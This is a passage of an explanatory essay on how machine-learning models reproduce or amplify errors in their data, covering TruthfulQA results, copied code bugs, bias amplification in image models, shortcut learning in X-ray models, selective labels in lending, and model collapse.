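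The table shows how human judges rated the answers of four GPT-3 models, in percent. An evasive answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
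| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 18.6 |

A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions. The largest GPT-3 gave more false answers than the smallest, mainly because it gave fewer uninformative ones. About a fifth of the models' informative answers were true at every size.

The multiple-choice version is better evidence of imitation, because a model can't score well on it by being vague. It compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false answers, and larger models did worse on this version too. In the GPT-Neo/J family, which is similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 12% less truthful than the smallest.

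Lin and colleagues kept 437 of their questions only because the largest GPT-3 didn't consistently answer them correctly, which biases the comparison against that model. On the other 380, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.258 for the third-smallest, then rose to 0.284 for the largest. The trend is weaker on these questions, though the largest model still did worse than the smallest.

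To check whether odd wording caused the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Both results suggest that the models had difficulty with the misconceptions themselves.

Instructing the largest model to be careful raised its share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1% without further training. However, only 21.4% of its answers were both true and informative, so the instruction mostly made the model avoid answering more often.

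### Why newer models score higher

Later models reversed the trend. The 2025 update *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. It attributes much of this to post-training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. At the same level of general ability, chat models score substantially higher than models that have only been pretrained.

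This fits the idea that negative feedback corrects imitated errors, but post-training also includes good demonstrations. Gopher was among the first models to improve, and its developers had filtered its pretraining text more heavily for scientific and other high-quality sources. According to the update, pretrained models without post-training now also seem to improve with size. Better data and greater ability may therefore also account for part of the change.

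The scores are also hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been public since 2021. A model that has read them has, in effect, trained on positive examples for exactly these questions, and it may still repeat a misconception that isn't on the list. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tested several models for this kind of contamination and flagged Gemma-7B on TruthfulQA. Some of the answer key is also incomplete or out of date. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) updated 238 entries after checking them against official and other sources.

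A model can also score well without knowing the facts. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), calculated that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version without using the questions. The benchmark's creators replaced that version with pairs of one true and one false answer, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging by the Cover* that these pairs contain clues too. Their classifier identifies the true answer 68.9% of the time without the question, using only six features of the answer, such as its length and the number of negative words. Negative words are the strongest clue, because the right response to a misconception is often "No".

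Namjoo and colleagues then checked whether a model would learn this clue from the data. They trained classifiers on top of existing language models to separate true answers from false ones, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negative words, the hedging and the greater length. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time. It reached 45.0% after training on 476 pairs selected to weaken the clues, but 24.2% after training on random sets of the same size, so the gain came from the selection. The classifier learned the clue even though all these training sets included false answers marked as false.

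*MedRedFlag* (2026) tests current models on real users' health questions that rest on a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of cases but went along with it in 73%. If both figures cover the same responses, at least 61% of them did both, for example by correcting the patient and then giving the advice they asked for. Imitation of web text could cause this, but so could post-training that rewards helpfulness.

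### Bugs from public code

Public code contains many bugs, often alongside later versions that fix them. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) examines single-statement bugs. Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, helped avoid some of them, but it reproduced known bugs word for word up to twice as often as the known correct code.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, repeated this kind of test on seven models, including GPT-4o. They took 546 bugs from open-source Java projects, gave each model the code before the faulty line, and compared the line it wrote next with both the buggy original and the fix. On average, each model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of lines in normal code. On average, 44.44% of a model's buggy lines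 matched the historical bug exactly, and for GPT-4o, 82.61% did.

An exact match suggests that a model memorised the bug, but it isn't proof. In one example, a program needs to read two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, but the programmer mistakenly wrote `p1` both times. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. It might have seen this code in training, or it might have repeated the pattern of the previous line, as the programmer probably did. At least one programmer had already made a mistake on each line in the test, so a model that had never seen the code would also find these lines unusually difficult. Testing the models on similar bugs written after their training ended would help separate the two explanations.

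The scoring is also limited because Guo and colleagues didn't run the programs. They measured how closely each line resembled the fix or the bug, so a correct line written differently can count as neither, or even as buggy.

Insecure code presents a similar problem. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant then based on Codex, write 1,689 programs for tasks where security mistakes are likely, and about 40% of the programs were vulnerable. Veracode, which sells security testing, reported in 2025 that 45% of the code samples in its tests of more than 100 models contained a security flaw. It also found that newer models wrote working code more often, but their code was no safer. The reason may be that developers check whether generated programs work but rarely check whether they are safe, and an insecure program can pass every ordinary test. Neither study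 shows how often human programmers make the same mistakes on these tasks.

### Exaggerating an imbalance in photographs

A model that copied frequencies would reproduce the imbalances in its data, but some models exaggerate them. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), studied models that identify the activity in a photograph and the people taking part. For each activity *a*, they measured how strongly it leans towards one gender:

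$$b(a, \text{woman}) = \frac{\text{pictures of } a \text{ with a woman}}{\text{pictures of } a \text{ with a woman or a man}}$$

They calculated this once from the training labels and once from the model's predictions on new pictures. For each activity, the amplification is the second figure minus the first, using the gender that was more common in training. They then averaged the amplification over all activities. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training pictures, but the model predicted a woman in 84% of the test pictures of cooking, an amplification of 17 percentage points.

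A model can learn the frequencies perfectly and still exaggerate them in its predictions. Suppose 67 of 100 pictures of cooking show a woman. In 60 pictures (40 women and 20 men), the person is easy to see, and the model labels them correctly. In the other 40 (27 women and 13 men), the person is blurred or turned away, so the model can rely only on how often cooks in the training data were women. If it always gives the most likely label, it labels all 40 "woman", which is wrong for the 13 men and brings its count of women to 80. If it picked each label at random according to its predicted probabilities, the count would be about 67.

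Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification by adjusting the predictions so that their overall gender ratios stayed close to those in the training data. The adjustment lowered amplification by 47.5% in one task and 40.5% in another, with almost no loss of accuracy. They didn't need new negative examples, but the corrected model still had the imbalance from the training data.

Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky argued in 2021 that the measure of bias amplification mixes two errors. A model might predict a cook's gender from the kitchen, or predict that a woman is cooking because she is a woman. They also pointed out that the measure doesn't properly account for how common each gender is overall. In a controlled study in 2022, Melissa Hall and colleagues found that amplification varies with a model's accuracy, its size and the amount of training data, and that it may depend on whether the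 group is easier to recognise than the correct label. This suggests that amplification is real but isn't a fixed property of training on biased data.

Much of the apparent amplification in image generators may come from a mismatch between test prompts and training captions. In 2023 Preethi Seshadri and colleagues compared the genders in Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in different occupations with those in its training pictures of the same occupations. The model seemed to exaggerate the imbalance considerably. Training captions often mention gender when it is unusual for the job, as in "female mechanic", but the test prompts never did. Much of the amplification disappeared when the researchers used only training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts.

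### X-ray models that recognise the hospital

Hospitals use different scanners, print different markings on their images and treat different patients. If one hospital has many more cases of a disease than another, a model can predict the disease partly by recognising the hospital. In a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

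The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia, reached an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on pictures from both sources reached 0.931 on new pictures from those sources, but only 0.815 on pictures from a third, in Indiana. Differences in patients or in how doctors record pneumonia could explain part of that drop.

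The COVID-19 pandemic made the problem worse, because researchers often got images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found that models trained on such data were almost perfect on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals. Maps of the image regions that most affected the predictions often highlighted text markers at the edge of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders, which have nothing to do with the disease.

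*Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) tried removing everything outside the lungs as a remedy, but concluded that a strong bias from the source of the pictures remained. The lungs themselves can look different on different equipment, so a model may be able to recognise where a picture came from without the text markers.

Models can also learn to recognize a condition from visible signs of its treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain to remove the air, and the drain is visible on later X-rays. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found in two large public datasets that models did worse at detecting collapsed lungs when the test excluded X-rays with drains. A model that relies on drains is least useful for undiagnosed patients, who need it most. However, patients without drains may also have smaller collapses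 that are harder to see, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop in performance.

All the models in these studies trained on both sick and healthy patients, so they had plenty of negative examples. But they had too few counterexamples, such as healthy patients with drains or infected patients from the collection that supplied the healthy ones. Even a correction that works on the original data may not work as well elsewhere. In 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that models corrected for demographic shortcuts were often no longer the fairest when tested at new hospitals.

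### Lenders who never see their wrong rejections

Training only on correct answers can reveal cases that a model's rule wrongly excludes. A lender, by contrast, can detect only the applicants it wrongly accepted, since it sees whether borrowers repay but not whether the people it rejected would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's decisions determine which outcomes it can observe.

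*Hidden Tails* (2026) gives figures from LendingClub, an American online lender. For 2012, the records cover 337,277 rejected applications and 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16.2%) ended in default. If LendingClub had accepted everyone, the default rate could in principle have been anywhere between 2.2% (if every rejected applicant had repaid) and 88.6% (if none had). Neither extreme is plausible, but the repayment records alone can't narrow the range.

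Lenders often try to infer how rejected applicants would have behaved from accepted borrowers who resemble them. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik found in 2004 that the assumption behind this method holds only under narrow conditions. The records of accepted and rejected applicants may also not be comparable. At LendingClub, the amount recorded for an accepted loan can be lower than the applicant requested, while the amount recorded for a rejected application is the full request.

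A wrong rejection can become permanent. Suppose a lender breaks even when 20% of borrowers default. In one town the true default rate is 10%, but by bad luck four of the lender's first ten borrowers there defaulted. The lender estimates a rate of 40% and stops lending in the town. It gets no new information from there, so its estimate stays at 40%, however many loans it makes elsewhere. If its estimate had been too low instead, it would have kept lending, seen more defaults than expected and corrected the mistake.

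With many small groups, some wrong rejections are almost certain. If a town's true default rate is 10%, the chance of at least three defaults in ten loans is about 7%. A lender with ten past loans in each of 100 such towns would therefore expect to reject about seven of them by chance.

Occasional exploration solves this. Suppose the town produces 500 applications a month and the lender approves one in 50 of them at random. After two months, it has made 20 more loans and can expect about two more defaults, which brings its estimate to 6 out of 30, or 20%. After a year, the estimate is about 16 out of 130, or 12%, and the lender has good reason to accept applicants from the town again. If the true default rate had been 40%, the lender would have lost money on about four loans a month to confirm that its rule was right. The choice has to be random, because a loan officer who picks the exceptions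 will choose the applicants who look safest, and their repayments are weak evidence about the others.

Some lenders have done this on a large scale. In the trial described in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), a digital lender in Nigeria selected 46,937 new applicants at random and approved half of them regardless of their credit score. Initial loan limits ranged from about $2.75 to $35.75, which kept the possible loss on each person small. The researchers found that automatic approval improved applicants' subjective well-being. The lender could not have learned of this benefit from its normal records, though the finding doesn't show that the credit score predicted repayment poorly. For *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023), another lender approved every application for three weeks so that researchers could test a credit model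 on all applicants. It had previously approved only 36.58% of first applications.

Exploration can also be more selective. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) applies it to job applications at a large company, where outcomes are known only for applicants who got an interview. Its algorithm raises the scores of applicants whose prospects are uncertain but might be very good. The researchers estimate that this would select better candidates than the company's recruiters did and increase diversity. A standard prediction model also improved on the recruiters but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The estimates rely on past records, so they depend on assumptions about applicants the company never interviewed.

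Recommender systems that learn from clicks have the same problem, since users can't click on something they never see. If a system hasn't shown anyone a new song, retraining on clicks may make it even less likely to show that song. In 2018 Allison Chaney and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback loop and found that it made users' choices more alike without making the recommendations more useful to them. The simulation doesn't show how strong the effect is on a real platform.

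Sometimes a system can observe the outcome whatever it decides. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* describes a crypto trading program that keeps tracking the prices of tokens it rejected. This lets it check its rejections without risking money, although buying a token might have changed its price.

### Retraining on a model's own output

Developers create another loop when they train new language models on text generated by older ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on real text, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. Quality declined with each generation, a process they called model collapse. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data.

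Rare outputs disappear first. Suppose a valid phrase makes up 1% of the data and each new dataset contains 100 samples. The chance that the phrase doesn't appear in a new dataset is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the next model trains only on a dataset without the phrase, it has no examples to learn it from, and later generations can't recover it.

Whether this happens depends on what developers do with the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) analyses simple linear models in which each step either replaces the old data or adds to it. Estimating an average shows why the two approaches give different results. The unit of error here is the expected squared error of a single estimate from a real sample. Each generation then draws a new sample of the same size from the latest estimate.

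- If each sample replaces the last, every generation adds another error of 1, so the total after *n* generations is *n*.
- If generation *i* instead uses a purely synthetic sample *i* times as large, it adds 1/*i*, and the total grows slowly but without limit.
- If all the samples accumulate, the newest one makes up only a share 1/*i* of the data, so its error shifts the estimate by only 1/*i* as much. The squared error it adds is 1/*i*².

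| Generation | Replace | Replace with larger samples | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

When data accumulate, the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, even though only 1% of the data is real by generation 100. *Position* (2025) uses results of this kind to argue that collapse isn't inevitable even if the share of real data falls towards zero. It also quotes researchers who disagree and hold that collapse generally persists unless developers remove all but a vanishing share of the synthetic data.

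The two sides partly use different standards. In the example, accumulation keeps the error at 1.63 after 100 generations, so there is no runaway decline, but 100 samples of real data would have reduced the error to 0.01. Synthetic data therefore looks harmless compared with the first generation but very poor compared with the same amount of real data.

Even where collapse is certain, it can be slow. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that complete replacement forces collapse for data from a normal distribution. After *T* generations, the expected distance from the true distribution, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), is at least

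$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{T^2 d}{128\,\pi\, n}\right)$$

where *d* is the effective number of dimensions and *n* is the smallest sample size. With 100 dimensions and 100,000 samples, this minimum is only 2.5% after 100 generations, though it reaches 92% after 1,000. The actual distance may be larger. The paper adds that keeping even 1% real data changes the picture.

Keeping the original data protects a model from drifting away from it, but doesn't correct mistakes already in it and may not stop them from spreading. Suppose 60% of the original answers to a question repeat the same misconception, and each model always writes its most likely answer, so every generated answer contains the misconception. If developers keep the original answers and each time add as many generated answers as there were originals, the misconception appears in 80% of the answers after the first addition and 96% after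 the ninth.
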